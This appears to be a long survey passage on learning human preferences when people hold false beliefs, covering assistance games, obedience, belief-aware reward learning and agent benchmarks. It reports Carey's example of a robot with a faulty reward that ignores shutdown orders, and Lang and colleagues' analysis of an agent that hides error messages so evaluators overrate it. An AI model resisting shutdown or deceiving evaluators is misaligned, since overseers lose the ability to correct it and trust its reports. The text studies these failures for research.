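Gong and Zhang's method estimates the owner's beliefs, which the robot can use again. If the robot knows that its owner thinks the umbrella will make it spill the coffee, it can correct the owner or interpret the owner's next request with that belief in mind. The method requires the assumption that the owner plans sensibly given those beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy's method doesn't need that assumption, but the values it learns apply only to the environment in the clips. In a longer corridor, the robot would not know what the person expected at the left end.

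Once the learner has the reward, it can still find where a person may be mistaken by computing each cell's true value and comparing it with the person's estimate. In the corridor, the person values cell 1 as if it were one step from the treasure, when it is six steps away. The learner can't tell from this whether the person believes the corridor wraps around, has a hidden tunnel or contains a second treasure, but it can ask about cell 1.

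## Assistance games with a mistaken human

A robot that works beside someone can learn what they want while helping them. The usual model of this is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one reward that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by a list:

⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

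The states S, dynamics T and discount factor γ are those of a Markov decision process, except that the human and the robot each have a set of actions, A_H and A_R, and both players' actions affect the next state. Θ is the set of goals the human might have, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward when the goal is θ. Both players know P₀, the prior over starting states and goals. At each step, both players see the state and each other's actions.

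Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. A human working alone would make two staples. If the human did that here, the robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples, a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50.

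The definition lists only one transition function, T, and the goal θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. So under this definition the human knows how the environment works, although the paper doesn't describe it that way.

### Two tins of coffee

Suppose a person is filling two flasks with coffee for a walk. The kitchen has a red tin of regular and a blue tin of decaf, and the two coffees look the same. In the first step of the game, the person hands the robot a tin, and the robot fills one flask from whichever tin it chooses. In the second step, the person fills the other flask alone. Each flask filled with the coffee the person wants is worth 10 points, and nobody tastes either flask until the walk. The person wants decaf but thinks the red tin holds decaf and the blue tin holds regular, so they hand the robot the red tin.

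A robot that assumes the person knows what it knows concludes that the person wants regular. Because it is certain of this, it doesn't ask, and it fills its flask from the red tin. The person does the same, and they score nothing.

Now suppose the robot assigns probability q to the person having the tins backwards, and at first thinks they are equally likely to want regular or decaf. Once the person hands over the red tin, the probability that they want decaf is also q. The robot can ask "Regular or decaf?", which uses up 1 point of the person's patience, or explain that the red tin is the regular, which takes longer and uses up 2.

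| What the robot does | Expected score | q = 0.02 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills its flask with the likelier coffee and says nothing | 20 − 20q, or 10 if q is above ½ | 19.6 | 16 | 10 |
| Asks, then fills its flask | 19 − 10q | 18.8 | 17 | 11 |
| Asks, and explains if the answer reveals a mistake | 19 − 2q | 18.96 | 18.6 | 17.4 |
| Explains straight away | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

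The robot does best to act without speaking if q is below 1/18, to ask first if q is between 1/18 and ½, and to explain immediately if q is above ½. The question has to be about the coffee, because everyone who had just handed over the red tin would answer yes to "Shall I use the red tin?"

Even if a robot had watched someone swap the tins and so knew for certain what the person wanted, it should still tell the person about the swap. It could fill its own flask correctly without saying anything, but the person would then fill the other flask from the wrong tin. If the robot were filling both flasks, it would have nothing to gain by explaining.

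The solution to the standard game is the best pair of policies the players could agree on in advance, given the true dynamics. Under any sensible agreement, a person who wants decaf hands over the blue tin, so solving the game better would not reproduce the person's mistake. To allow for the mistake, the robot needs a second hidden variable for what the person believes and a model of how someone with that belief would act.

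### Reading actions as lessons

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, the human made one of each item in order to teach. A robot that expects teaching can draw stronger conclusions from what people do, which is a risk if it is wrong about them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study this risk with a person who walks along a pavement beside some grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person, who just heads for the goal, is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person, who wants to teach the robot, always takes the grass. A robot that starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it gives a probability of 2/3 to the grass being forbidden, and if it assumes the person is pedagogic, it is certain that the grass is forbidden.

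Milli and Dragan prove that it is worse to interpret a literal person as a teacher than a teacher as a literal person. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and the robot that expects one, H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic pair, and U their shared score:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best partner for the human it expects. The middle one holds because a person who teaches the literal robot does at least as well with it as one who doesn't.

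They also used data from 60 people who had steered through a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or took away points. Some of these people knew that a learner would watch them. The robot had to work out which of eight possible rewards they had been given. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though the difference was not significant. One reason may be that only 70% of the would-be teachers fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations, a mixture like this lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, too small a drop to explain the whole result.

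The theorem assumes that people's attempts at teaching help, or at least do no harm. A person who has the tins backwards can violate this assumption, because they will wave the red one when they try to be especially clear. So the theorem doesn't show that a robot should also keep to the simpler assumption about beliefs and treat everyone as well informed.

Milli and Dragan also warn that a model can be better at predicting people's actions but worse at inferring their goals, and this warning does apply to models of belief. Their proof uses nine observations of people with two possible goals and three possible actions. In three of the nine, the person takes the middle action, once with the first goal and twice with the second. A model that matches the observed frequencies exactly gives the person's actual goal a probability of ½ in each of these three cases, or 1/8 for all three. A less accurate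 model, which exaggerates how often people with the second goal take the middle action, gives 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.15. The less accurate model does better because the second goal is twice as common in the data, while the robot's prior treats the two goals as equally common, so the model's exaggeration partly corrects the prior's error. A robot's designers therefore can't choose a model of people's beliefs only by how well it predicts people's actions.

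Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the robot that expects teaching. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. The next block for shape A has to go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. A literal robot assumes that half of the people building B would start at the side, so when the human places a block there, its probability for A rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). Starting from 0.3, the probability reaches only 0.46, so the robot puts a block on top and completes B. If the human starts with a block on top instead, the robot completes B by adding one at the side, so a human who wants A cannot stop the robot from building B.

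A robot that expects the person to be teaching it infers that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, so it builds A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. This depends on the human and the robot using the same facts to work out the same code, in which a block at the side means A. With the tins, the two start from different facts, and a more responsive robot would only act on the wrong message sooner.

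Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also try to make the games easier to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had reduced the search for the best pair of policies to a partially observable Markov decision process for a single planner, with one hidden state for every combination of world state and goal. The number of actions this planner must choose from grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed that exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and solved larger problems. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider even this method too slow for a robot to run while it works. They prove that one round of the human and robot reasoning about each other is enough to solve the whole game exactly, provided the human's first action can reveal the goal.

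These savings don't carry over directly to mistaken people, because Malik and colleagues assume that the human is "a full information agent", which the person with the tins is not. A robot that also had to consider ten possible sets of beliefs would have ten times as many hidden states.

### Orders that rest on a mistake

A robot may also have to decide whether to obey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who orders an action at each step and a robot that either carries it out or does something else. The human sometimes gives bad orders at random. A robot that infers the human's preferences from all the orders so far, and acts on those preferences, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, but it can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

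This holds if the robot's model is right. In simulations where the human cared about ten features of each action, a robot that left some of them out disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot that also considered irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders, say, and checks each time whether it would have chosen the same action after inferring the person's preferences from that order alone. The ordered and chosen actions nearly always match for a robot with the right features. If they often differ, the robot is probably missing a relevant feature and should go on obeying.

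This check would not detect a false belief. An order to use the red tin makes sense from someone who wants regular coffee, so the robot would see nothing odd in it, however often the person repeated it. More orders would not correct the robot's inference, although they do when the mistakes are random.

The case for disobedience also has a more dangerous weakness. Theorems about these games show that a robot that departs from its instructions will do no harm on average if it has the correct posterior over the human's goals. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which the posterior is wrong. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50. The human knows which value is correct. In one game out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot computes +54 where the true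 value is −50.

A robot with this bug takes the risky action no matter what the human says, and ignores any later order to shut down. Its faulty calculation values carrying on at either 2 or 54 points, both better than the 0 it would get for shutting down. It loses 50 points in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 per game. That is more than the 2 points the human can gain at best, so the expected score is negative whatever the human does. If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can get an average of 0.9 points. But this stops working if the robot can find a route that avoids the states where the command is available.

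Carey's bug is in the robot's reward, but a wrong model of the human's beliefs could have a similar effect. A robot that is sure the person has the tins backwards will interpret "No, the red one!" as another request for decaf. The person could still correct the robot by saying "I want regular", since that doesn't depend on which tin is which. But if the robot attributed that statement to some further confusion, the person could not correct it. Carey concludes that a shutdown command should depend on as little of the robot's model as possible, such as one small module that people have verified.

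### What the human thinks happened

People can know exactly how an environment works and still be wrong about what a robot has done in it, because they see only part of it. Emmons and colleagues (2024) extended assistance games to such cases. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes the human in that work as having some idea of how the robot tends to behave and reasoning correctly from what they see. The robot may still interfere with the human's information and leave them less certain about the state of the world. The human in these games is ignorant rather than misled, and Lang and Forré suggest adding faulty beliefs as a next step.

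Faulty beliefs already matter when people rate or compare what an agent has done. The methods that learn from people's choices between clips assumed that people could see what happened in each clip. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an agent installs software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can switch off error messages, so a log that mentions no installation could mean that the agent skipped the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the error.

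A matrix B represents the evaluator's beliefs. It has a row for each log the evaluator might see and a column for each trajectory, meaning each sequence of events that might have happened. Each entry is the probability the evaluator gives to that trajectory after seeing that log. Here is a small version with invented numbers.

| Log | Installed, errors on | Installed, errors off | Failed, errors on | Failed, errors off | Skipped | How good it looks |
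|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Shows an error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| *True value* | 6 | 4 | −5 | −8 | 0 | |

The last column is the true value of each trajectory averaged over the evaluator's beliefs, or B·G if G is the list of true values. Evaluators usually choose the log that looks better. Their choices follow the same kind of formula as choices between clips, with B·G as the score.

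Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback treats these choices as judgements of what happened. Suppose the installation works half the time. To the human, an attempt then looks worth 0 on average with error messages on and 2.1 with them off. The agent therefore learns to switch them off, although the true averages are 0.5 with them on and −2 with them off.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent makes itself look better by making the evaluator overestimate it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that the evaluator won't underestimate it. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, and leaves no time to plan the next week's. Suppose that each trajectory always produces the same observations, and that an agent is optimal by the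 evaluator's choices but not by the true values. Lang and colleagues prove that this agent must have at least one of the two faults, compared with a truly optimal agent that the choices would not favour.

### What remains unknown when the matrix is known

A learner that knows B can look for true values that would explain the evaluator's choices, but it may find more than one set that does. In the table, the success log looks worth 5 because the evaluator averages 6 and 4. Values of −10 with error messages on and 20 with them off would also average 5 and lead to exactly the same choices. A learner that settled on those values would switch off the messages every time, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

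Lang and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant added to every value, the choices leave open exactly the following set of changes to G:

ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

Ker B contains every change that leaves the last column the same. Im Γ contains the lists of trajectory values that rewards on individual states could produce, since a trajectory's value must be the sum of such rewards. This second requirement sometimes removes the ambiguity completely. In another example, where the agent can print a long, tiresome log to prove that it has installed the NumPy package, the choices do determine the true values.

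Lang and colleagues tested this on a simulated evaluator in four versions of the two examples. The ordinary method learned the wrong behaviour in all four, while a learner with the correct belief matrix learned the best behaviour in three. Ambiguity caused the remaining failure. It was also present in one of the successes, and they attribute that success to luck.

Nobody will know a real evaluator's matrix B exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in B causes only a small error in the inferred values. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result for inverse reinforcement learning, in which slightly wrong dynamics could lead to a very wrong reward. In the coin-flip example, the error came from a change in the reward that behaviour could not reveal, and such changes are impossible when there is no ambiguity.

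### Crediting what the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré suppose that people judge a few features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, since a person who reads a log of thousands of lines does not form a probability for everything that could have produced it. The true value of the code is the sum, over the features, of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. The person's rating is the same sum, but uses the strengths they believe the features have. The learner should therefore attribute the rating to the features as the person believes them to be.

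In a 2017 experiment, people evaluated videos of a simulated robot hand. Sometimes the hand was only in front of a ball, but the evaluators thought it was grasping the ball and approved. A learner that accounted for this mistake could infer that people like grasping, and reward real grasps from then on.

This works only if people's beliefs are varied enough. In Lang and Forré's toy example, an evaluator rates blocks of code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block is valid but contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. If the evaluator notices no vulnerabilities in the other blocks either, the ratings don't depend on how the evaluator feels about vulnerabilities, and the learner could end up rewarding code that contains them.

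Suppose the evaluator also rates a second valid block, with a vulnerability that they do notice. If validity is worth 2 to them and a vulnerability −6, they rate the first block 2 and the second −4. For a learner that uses only the real code, the two blocks have the same features but contradictory ratings. A learner that also takes into account what the evaluator noticed can attribute the difference of 6 to the vulnerability and correct the value of the first block to −4.

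Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. This holds whenever the real feature list of every possible trajectory is a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator attributed to things they rated. The model can therefore be complete even if evaluators make many mistakes, as long as they sometimes recognise each kind of problem that matters.

The learner recovers the right values if its belief model is complete and covers the evaluator's, even if the two models don't match. Covering the evaluator's model means being able to reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that it allows. In a second toy example, a hand has to press a button in a grid of four cells. The evaluator looks from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. A learner that allows a different reward for every position can add a point for a press in one position and subtract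 a point for its mirror image without changing any rating. This ambiguity disappears if the learner assumes that only presses can earn reward and that mirrored and rotated scenes are worth the same, as they are to this evaluator.

Lang and Forré suggest building such a model in practice by using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. A second version of the AI model would stand in for the evaluator. It could be the same model shown only what the evaluator saw, the same model told to think like a typical human evaluator, or a less capable version from earlier in training. The learner would fit weights on the second version's features to predict the evaluator's ratings, then apply those weights to the first version's features.

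Lang and Forré's paper has no experiments, but it cites evidence that the problem is real, including work in which language models misled evaluators with little time or expertise into overrating their answers. Beyond the proofs, support for the remedy comes from the simulated evaluator in the earlier paper, whose beliefs the researchers had set. Lang and Forré are most doubtful about using a model to stand in for the evaluator. A model told to think like a person who misses the vulnerability may write what that person would write while still representing the vulnerability internally. The learner would then attribute the rating to something the person never saw.

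## Users whose requests rest on a mistake

A programmer runs a Python script, gets an error about a missing module and asks a coding agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but in another Python environment, a separate set of packages that the script isn't using. Reinstalling it there wouldn't fix the error.

*Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce BASIS, a benchmark of 390 cases in which a user's request to a language model follows from a false belief. The benchmark was first released as SynchToM and revised in October 2026. An agent using true-world inference would assume that the programmer knows where the package is and wants a fresh copy anyway. Hardly anyone wants that, so it is easy to guess that the programmer wants the script to run. It is harder to notice that the request won't achieve this.

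### From an error message to a request

In the formal picture, the true state s* is where the package really is. The user can't see it. They see only an observation o, the error message, which would look the same if the computer didn't have the package at all. From this the user forms a belief b, a probability distribution over possible states that gives little weight to the true one, and makes a request g that fits the belief. The user's actions follow the same kind of exponential rule as those of the pilots and the walkers:

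π(a | h, g, b) ∝ exp(E[Q(s, a; g)]), averaging over states s drawn from b

Here h is the history so far, and Q(s, a; g) is how much action a would help with g in state s. The agent sees the observation, the request and the user's actions so far, τ, and works backwards to the belief:

P(b | o, g, τ) ∝ P(τ | o, g, b) × P(b | o, g)

The last factor is the agent's knowledge of common misconceptions.

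As with repeated presses of the wrong switch, each attempt to reinstall the package is more evidence that the user believes it is missing. A real user might start to doubt this after the first attempt failed, but the formula treats the belief as fixed.

Ruan and colleagues use g both for a goal such as "resolve the bug" and for the request the user types. These are equivalent when the user is right, but not when the request rests on a mistake. If the agent used "reinstall the package" as the goal in the formula, reinstalling would be useful in every state, and the agent could learn nothing about the user's beliefs from what they tried.

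### A hundred coding sessions

To find out how often real requests go wrong like this, Ruan and colleagues asked experienced software engineers to annotate 100 sessions from a public dataset. The dataset, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to log their work with coding agents.

In 53 of the 100 sessions, the annotators judged the user's instruction complete and correct. It was incomplete in 24, incorrect in 14, and both in 9. They traced 25 of these 47 flawed instructions to the user's limited view of the project and 17 to the user's preferences, experience or expertise. The flaws in the other five were unrelated to the user's state of mind.

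In 22 of the 47 sessions, the agent carried out the instruction literally. In 16, it asked a question that accepted the user's mistaken framing, the equivalent of asking the programmer which version of the package to reinstall. In the remaining nine (19.1%), it noticed the problem and adapted.

The 47% figure probably overstates how often users are wrong. The researchers chose only sessions with more than eight turns, and sessions that begin with a good instruction may well be shorter. An incomplete instruction doesn't always involve a false belief either, and only 23 of the 100 instructions contained something incorrect. Baumann and colleagues also point out that the developers were early adopters who had opted in to logging.

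Many of the flawed instructions may still have led to usable work. Across the whole dataset, a language model rated 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Users did much of the correcting themselves, since they objected to the agent's output or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. The agents rarely stopped to ask questions.

### Asking about the belief first

The cases in BASIS come from four areas: software, teaching, personal preferences and cultural differences. In one case, a Western cook making Chinese hot pot asks for help dissolving sesame paste in a large pot of boiling water. The cook thinks the paste is a soup concentrate, like miso or a stock cube, but it is for a dipping sauce. One model, InternLM, suggested adding egg yolk or starch to make the paste mix with the water. GPT-5 told the cook that the paste was not meant for stock.

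For the main comparison, Ruan and colleagues asked each model either for a solution alone or for the user's belief and background first and then a solution. Another language model had turned each correct answer into a checklist of yes-or-no items, and the score is the percentage of items the solution covers. These are the averages over the four areas:

| Model | Solution alone | Belief and background first | The same, with ten turns of history |
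|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.6 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |

All four models did better overall when they first considered what the user believed, although Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on the preference cases. OpenAI and Anthropic already had stronger models at the time of the revision, so the scores are better evidence about the effect of considering the user's beliefs first than about the best models can do.

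A model might also do better simply because it writes more before answering. To test this, the researchers asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 26.0 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 20.7, barely above their scores for a solution alone, so extra reasoning by itself does not explain the gain. But asking what the user believes also gives the model a hint that the belief may be wrong, and in BASIS it always is. A fairer comparison would be to tell the model that the request might rest on a mistake, without asking what the mistake was.

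The marking may also account for some of the gain. The prompt for writing the checklists requires an answer to refute the user's misconception explicitly, so a model that gave the right fix without mentioning the misconception could lose points. A model is more likely to mention the misconception if it has just described it.

The models improved much more when they could also read ten turns in which the user tried things and saw the results (last column). These turns reveal the state of the computer as well as the user's belief. For example, when the programmer tries to install the package, the programmer and the agent both learn that it is already there. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from understanding the user.

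### Swapped beliefs and a trained model

In another test, the researchers gave the models a description of the user's belief and background instead of asking them for one. Correct descriptions generally improved the solutions. When the researchers swapped descriptions at random between cases, every model's average score fell below its score without any description.

So the models were using the content of the descriptions, and extra text about a user was not enough to help. But a swapped description may make no sense for the problem, like a belief about sesame paste attached to a database error, and could worsen the results just by distracting the model. A stricter test would use a different but plausible mistake about the same problem. The correct descriptions also contain a clue to the answer, since each one rules out an explanation that the user finds convincing.

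Ruan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, on similar cases. The solution counted for 40% of its reward, the belief and the user's background for 25% each, and the format for 10%. Its average solution score rose from 11.1 to 15.1 with no history, and from 31.6 to 41.1 with ten turns of history.

In one software case, a developer can connect to a database from an application but not from the command line. The developer blames how the command-line tool reads file paths and asks for a fix. The untrained model agreed and changed the paths. The trained model correctly described the developer's theory, but worked out that the security settings were never reaching the tool. The researchers picked this pair of answers for its clear contrast. They rewarded beliefs and solutions together, so practice at solving the problems could have produced the gain on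 its own. Training a second model on the solution reward alone would test this.

### A benchmark without correct users

A language model invented all the users in BASIS. Its instructions were to make them firmly convinced of their theory and have them respond to failure by trying harder in the same direction. This makes their beliefs easier to infer than those of someone who hesitates or tries two things at once. Human reviewers gave the cases at least 4 out of 5 on most criteria, including realism, but they were judging how believable the users were, not how common such users are.

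Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models in the table, marked the answers. A model may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own. The checklists limit this bias, and on a sample of 300 answers the model's marks for solutions agreed closely with people's (a weighted kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Any bias would matter more for ranking the models than for comparing two ways of asking the same model.

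The most important limitation of BASIS is that every user in it is mistaken. The benchmark can therefore measure how often an agent repairs a bad request, but not how often it overrides a good one. An agent that assumed every request was mistaken, and never carried one out as given, would not score any lower for it.

BASIS doesn't measure how often an agent overrides sound requests, which could easily matter more than how often it repairs mistaken ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found false assumptions in about 13% of 100 real questions to a chatbot. Suppose the same share of 1,000 requests rest on a mistake, and two agents each repair 40% of those, or 52 requests. BASIS would give them the same score. But if one agent overrides 2% of the 870 sound requests and the other overrides 30%, the first spoils about 17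 requests and the second spoils 261.

A benchmark can measure both kinds of error by pairing each case with a near copy in which the agent should do the opposite. *AgentAbstain* (2026) has 263 such pairs, though the reason to hold back is not always a user's false belief. The 17 models tested acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted, but held back in only 59.1% of the cases where they should have. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both cases correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

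Ruan and colleagues also tried their idea on two benchmarks for teams of agents, where agents can have different information without any of them being wrong. In HiddenBench, each agent has part of the evidence for a group decision. An instruction to consider what the others know, lack and believe raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 67.4 to 75.3, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 71.5 to 79.2. This suggests that thinking about beliefs can help with more than mistaken users. But the instruction also told agents that they could share evidence the others might lack, which is good advice for this task anyway.

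### Knowing a belief and acting on it

Models are now very good at answering questions about what characters in short stories believe. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) had models record step by step what each character saw and believed before the models answered. Claude Opus averaged 95.9% on five standard tests with this method, compared with about 82% for the best-known alternative. But the models only had to pick the right answer, and nobody in the stories needed their help.

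*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists three reasons why a model might describe a belief correctly and still fail to act on it. The model may lack the ability after all. It may have the ability but use it only when prompted. Or it may represent the belief internally without that representation affecting how it chooses actions. The gain on BASIS from asking about beliefs first fits the second explanation best, since asking gave the models no new information about the user.

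Other results suggest that prompting is not always enough. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) instructed 16 models that work with images and text to reason about others' beliefs at a given depth, but their behaviour did not reliably change. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents in simulated homes. On the harder tasks, seven models averaged 45% on questions about what their partners knew, but none completed any task in all three attempts.

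The scoring partly explains that contrast, because requiring three successes in a row is stricter than taking an average. On single attempts at the harder tasks, Gemini Pro succeeded 6.7% of the time and answered 63.3% of the belief questions correctly. On the standard tasks, it succeeded 39.2% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. So a model can sometimes coordinate with a partner without being able to report what the partner knows.

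The clearest evidence on users comes from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared true and false claims in otherwise identical requests. For example, a user asks an agent to delete a folder and adds that it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. On average, 27 older agents that usually acted when the claim was true did so in 95% of runs, compared with 28% when it was false. When the user left the claim out, they acted in 83% of runs where it would have been true and 67% where it would have been false. The agents were therefore much less likely to act on a mistaken belief when the user stated it, because they could check it against the record.

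A stated belief had the opposite effect when it concerned a record the agent hadn't opened. In one task, a user asked to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the search results displayed one reservation but gave the total as two. On such tasks, 18 older agents acted in 65% of runs, and in 78% when the user added that there was only one record. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which an agent accepts a user's loose description of a device instead of checking it with an available tool.

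The newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never acted on a false claim that a record was empty. When only one reservation matched, they cancelled it in at least 96% of runs, and they never cancelled when the search listed or counted a second match. This is good evidence that they can stop when a user is mistaken without obstructing a user who is right. It is weaker evidence of theory of mind, because an agent can notice that a sentence contradicts a record without considering what anyone believes. Stopping is also easier than working out what the user would want instead.

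The same models cancelled in at least 93% of runs when the search returned the first reservation with no sign of a second. In a customer-service test, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code, and the lookup returned the wrong one first. The two newest models they ran changed the wrong person's account in about one in five conversations. Belief-based inference can't help here, because the agent has the same false belief as the user. A lookup that required the customer's street before showing any account prevented the error, as long as the customer knew the street and gave it truthfully.

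### Rules for a doubtful request

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks the company's models to respect an instruction's "explicit wording and underlying intent". Under the spec, if a model suspects that an instruction is mistaken, the instruction does not apply, and the model should typically ignore it. The document also warns that a model told to "clean up my desktop" might delete all the files. To avoid such errors, the model should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified in August 2026 how models should handle "false or unsupported premises".

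A model that followed these rules would not reinstall the programmer's package just because the programmer asked. But if it only ignored the instruction and switched environments, the programmer would still have the false belief and might make the same request again.

Zhao and colleagues propose a more exact standard, which requires the agent to do one of three things for every claim an action depends on: see for itself that the claim is true, raise the matter with the user and have the user settle it, or tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The standard does not depend on how likely a mistake is, so it can require a question even when the user is almost certainly right.

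The third option would suit the programmer, because switching environments is easy to reverse. But agents seldom used it. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older agents a way to undo their actions, those that had been holding back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted when the search counted a second record, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs.

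## When the agent misjudges the designer's beliefs

An agent that models the designer's beliefs can get those beliefs wrong, and the designer's behaviour may never reveal the error. For example, a designer who wants the kitchen light on but confuses its switch with the study's will reward the same switch as a designer who wants the study light on and knows which switch controls it. Two researchers have proved a more general and more severe version of this problem.

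### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains everything that comes between what people want and what they do, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. An observer sees only the policy π. A pair (p, R) is compatible with that policy if

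p(R) = π

The observer in their proof knows how the environment works and knows the person's policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every state. Even so, the observer cannot rule out any reward function. For every reward function R, at least one planner turns R into π, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce π.

Some compatible pairs are very easy to build:

- **The person wants nothing.** The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces π regardless.
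- **The person wants to do exactly what they do.** The reward is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **The person hates doing exactly what they do.** The reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Another pair starts from the truth. Suppose the person really has reward R and planner p. Let −p be a planner that flips the sign of whatever reward it receives and then does what p would do. Then

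(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Someone who had the opposite goals, and always chose the worst plan for achieving them, would behave exactly as the designer does. An agent that settled on this explanation would work against the designer at every step.

When many explanations fit, the usual advice is to prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Running the planner on the reward produces π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. The three pairs in the list consist of π and a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The reversed pair has only two more minus signs than the true one.

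The true pair is probably more complex than the policy π, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains the prices people would pay, but the true pair must also contain enough information to work out what they should have paid.

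This last step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single character stands for the true pair. The argument about the reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the true pair were very simple, its reverse would be almost as simple, and an agent could not use simplicity to tell a reward from its negative.

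Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily help either, because each planner can also account for the new behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs what they call normative assumptions about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone cannot supply. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since we often agree about who is being irrational.

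### The same problem with beliefs

It may seem that this problem would go away if the agent assumed that nobody plans backwards. Suppose every designer does what is best according to their own beliefs. If T(s | a) is the probability the designer gives to outcome s after action a, then the designer expects action a to be worth

Q(a) = Σ_s T(s | a) R(s)

Swapping the same two outcomes in both T and R leaves every Q(a) unchanged. A designer who wants A and has a false belief can therefore act exactly like one who wants B and has a true belief. With two rooms, a designer who has the wiring reversed acts the same as one who plans backwards. With ten rooms, there are more than 3.6 million ways to relabel the outcomes.

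Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Alice calls in both cases, even though her goals and her beliefs about who will win are opposite.

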